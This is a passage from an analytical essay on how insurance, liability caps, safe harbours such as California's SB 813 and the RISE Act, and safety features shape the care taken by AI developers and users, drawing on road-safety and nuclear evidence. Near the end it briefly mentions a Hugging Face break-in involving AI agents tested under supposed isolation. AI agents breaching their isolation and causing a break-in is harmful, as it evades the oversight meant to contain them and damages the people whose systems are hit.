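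An exclusion shifts the loss back to the operator, which then has the full $4,000 incentive to check, if it knows about the exclusion and has enough money to cover the loss. Otherwise the operator takes no more care than before, and the victim has no insurer to pay her. The Verisk clauses probably matter less to the clinic than to a shop whose chatbot gives dangerous advice, because malpractice policies usually cover a physician's missed diagnosis.

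Other insurers now sell policies made for AI, and Bauer reports limits in the tens of millions for a single organisation. In spring 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering one through insurers at Lloyd's of London. According to the Financial Times, it pays when a system performs worse than it did at the start, for instance when a chatbot's accuracy drops from 95% to 85%. Someone has to measure the system before cover begins, which is a form of care. The operator also remains responsible for the 5% of errors the chatbot made at the start. However, the policy weakens the operator's reason to watch for deterioration, unless the insurer watches too.

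The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched in July 2025, combines insurance with an audit against its own standard for AI agents. This comes closer to a premium that reflects how much checking is done, if the standard measures what prevents accidents. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often lack the information or the motive to make their customers safer. AI makes the information problem worse, because insurers can learn little about this year's model from claims against last year's.

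Nobody seems to have measured whether organisations with AI insurance check the AI's decisions less or have more accidents. The policies are new, and insurers rarely publish claims data.

### Evidence from cars and fuel tanks

Car insurance provides some of the best evidence that being insured makes people less careful. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied American states between 1970 and 1998, when many of them made insurance compulsory. They estimate that each one-percentage-point fall in the share of drivers without insurance raised road deaths by about 2%, and that no-fault laws, which restrict lawsuits between drivers, raised them by about 6%. The no-fault estimate supports Cummins and colleagues against Loughran in the dispute over those laws.

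States that change their insurance laws may differ from others in ways that also affect road deaths, so the estimates depend on how well the statistics allow for this. Sarit Weisburd's (2015) study from Israel avoids that problem. Some employers there provide car insurance as a benefit, so a driver's cover doesn't simply reflect how risky he thinks he is. The study found that lowering what a driver would pay after an accident by $100 raised the chance of an accident by 1.7 percentage points. Drivers in both studies responded to insurance even though their own safety was at stake. A clinic's mistakes mainly endanger its patients, so it might respond more strongly.

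Insurance can reduce risk when premiums reflect it. Many American states ran funds that paid to clean up leaks from petrol stations' underground tanks, and owners' contributions hardly depended on how likely their tanks were to leak. When Michigan stopped relying on its fund, owners had to turn to private insurers, who charged more for riskier tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011) estimate that the change cut leaks by more than 20%, because owners closed or replaced bad tanks.

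An insurer can check a fuel tank's age and design. It can also ask whether a developer tested on old scanners or how many minutes a clinic allows per scan, but it cannot observe how hard the reviewing physician concentrates. The fuel tank result is therefore a better guide to developers' testing than to reviewers' effort.

### California's SB 813

A safe harbour could encourage care by making it a condition of legal protection. California's SB 813 began as an attempt to do this for AI. Its March 2025 version gave civil immunity for harm done by an AI system that a state-approved private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By May, lawmakers had reduced the immunity to a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's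 *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

The law that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 contains neither protection. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, under which a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. Hiring one is voluntary. If someone sues a developer or operator over harm, any audit it has had to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

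Lawyers are unsure what the phrase means. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. But courts generally admit relevant evidence anyway, so the clause may add little to what a careful developer could already tell a jury. An audit can also hurt the company that ordered it, because a companion law, AB 1405, requires audit reports to list remedies for any deficiencies found. If a developer never adopted a listed remedy for old scanners, a patient's lawyer could use that against it. This gives developers a strong reason to fix what an audit reveals, but also a reason to avoid audits if they don't want to fix anything.

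Industry opposition helped shape the law. BSA, a software trade group, welcomed amendments of 24 August that removed a planned standards commission and provisions for minimum safety standards. The criteria for designating auditors are not due until May 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how audits under the law affect developers.

### When a safe harbour raises care

The clinic example shows how the original idea could have either worked or backfired. Suppose the developer alone bears strict liability, so the clinic doesn't check. An audit costs $500, and a developer that passes it owes nothing. The table compares an audit that requires the test with one that only examines paperwork.

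| Legal protection | Patients can prove every case | Patients can prove 40% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | Developer tests | Developer doesn't test |
| Audit that requires the test | Developer tests | Developer tests |
| Audit of paperwork only | Developer doesn't test | Developer doesn't test |

When patients can prove only 40% of cases, the developer of an untested system expects to pay $4,000 in damages. Without a safe harbour, testing reduces that by only $1,600. With one, the developer spends $3,000 on the test and the audit and avoids the entire $4,000. The safe harbour increases care because the developer saves much more in damages by testing.

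The paperwork audit does the most damage where liability already gave the developer a reason to test. If patients can prove every case, the developer would have tested, but now it can spend $500 on the audit and owe nothing. Even the good audit has a drawback, because patients whose tumours the tested system misses get no compensation. The developer also has no reason to do more than the audit requires, which matters for a technology that changes faster than its standards. The presumption in the May 2025 draft would have been a compromise, because a patient could have rebutted it by showing that the developer knew about a problem the audit didn't cover.

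Much therefore depends on the auditors, who are usually paid by the companies they inspect. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a polluting factory as compliant, and the factories then cut their pollution. SB 813 forbids fees that depend on an audit's result, but it lets companies choose and pay their own auditors, who may still hope for repeat business.

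### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would give AI developers immunity from civil lawsuits over errors their systems make when professionals such as physicians and lawyers use them to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish the system's design specification and a description of its training, testing and limitations, and keep both up to date. It would lose the immunity if it acted recklessly or committed fraud.

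The bill requires developers to disclose what care they took but does not require them to take any. A developer could state that it had never tested its system on old scanners and still be immune. Disclosure could be enough for a well-informed clinic, which would bear the loss itself, see the gap in the documents, and pay for a test or buy from another developer. The small clinic in the earlier contract example lacked this disclosure. The bill protects a physician much less when her employer chose the system, because she learns of the danger but can do little about it.

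### Liability caps and nuclear power

A cap on damages weakens incentives just as a lack of assets does, so under strict liability a limit of $50,000 per tumour would stop the developer from testing. Evidence from medicine suggests that caps can reduce care. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black (2022) found that after five American states capped part of malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005, patient safety in their hospitals generally got worse compared with other states. Kessler and McClellan had found no such harm among heart patients. Both results can be true if the threat of a lawsuit leads to some useless treatment and some useful care.

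The Price–Anderson Act of 1957, which covers American nuclear power, is the most common model for capping catastrophic liability. Congress passed it because insurers would not offer enough cover and companies did not want to build reactors without a limit on their liability. The operator of a reactor site must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, for a total of about $16 billion. Congress would decide what to do about any damage above that amount.

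The cap weakens each operator's incentive to prevent the worst accidents. Economists' estimates of what this protection is worth vary widely. In 1990, Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million a year per reactor. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected that to about $2.3 million in 1998, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 in 2008. The value is hard to estimate because it depends on the probability of a disaster that has hardly ever happened. Weil's punitive damages have the same weakness.

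The shared layer of cover may instead reduce risk, because each operator pays for the others' accidents and so has a reason to care how they run their reactors. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. The industry's property insurer takes the institute's ratings into account. Federal inspectors also supervise these plants, so nobody can say how much of the later improvement in safety came from the shared liability.

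A similar scheme for AI would make a few leading developers pay for one another's disasters, which would give them a reason to share warnings and to object when a rival neglected safety. But the American government licenses reactors before they run, and no agency does that for AI models. Investigators can also trace a radiation leak to its reactor much more easily than they can trace a break-in to an AI agent. Copying Price–Anderson's liability cap without the licensing, compulsory insurance and shared payments would weaken developers' incentives to take care and leave out the measures that might strengthen them.

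### Safety features and risk compensation

Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that drivers had cancelled out the benefits of safer cars. American rules of the 1960s required features such as seat belts and steering columns that absorb the force of a crash. Peltzman used accident data from 1947 to 1965 to predict how many people would have died on the roads in later years without the rules, and found that actual deaths were no lower. Fewer people inside cars died than he had predicted, but there were more accidents and more pedestrian deaths. He attributed this to risk compensation, in which drivers took more chances because crashes had become less dangerous for them, and so put people outside the car at greater risk.

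Later studies support a weaker claim. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) used state data on seat belt use and found that belts reduced total road deaths, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly. Clifford Winston, Vikram Maheshri and Fred Mannering (2006), by contrast, studied drivers in Washington State and found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on accidents or injuries. They concluded that drivers had used the extra safety to travel faster.

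In a 2000 review of this research, James Hedlund suggested that people compensate for a safety feature if they notice it, it affects them, they gain something by taking more risk, and they are free to do so. Drivers can feel antilock brakes working and can use them to brake later. Automatic emergency braking, which most drivers rarely notice, seems to keep its benefit. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found in 2017 that emergency braking combined with a collision warning halved the rate at which cars hit the vehicle in front.

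Hedlund's conditions suggest which AI safety features could make users less careful. A filter that silently blocks dangerous outputs should have little such effect, because users don't notice it. A badge reading "double-checked by a second system" is more worrying, because the physician sees it every time, trusting it saves her effort, and nobody can tell how hard she looked. If her reduced care outweighed the second system's benefit, results would get worse, as they did in the earlier example when the system's accuracy rose from 90% to 95%.

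There is little direct evidence from studies of AI tools. In an experiment that Neil Perry and colleagues published in 2023, 47 people wrote security-related code, some of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe that it was secure. This shows false confidence, but the experiment did not test a safety feature. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied users of its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to interrupting the agent, so counting only approvals would have made them look careless.

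The Hugging Face break-in looks like risk compensation by a developer, since the agents' supposed isolation made a more dangerous test seem acceptable. One incident cannot show how often this happens.

No study seems to have given people the same AI tool with and without a visible safeguard and then measured both how much risk they took and how much harm followed. Such an experiment would be cheap to run by planting errors in the tool's output. For now, predictions about how people respond to AI safeguards rest mostly on evidence about how people drive.
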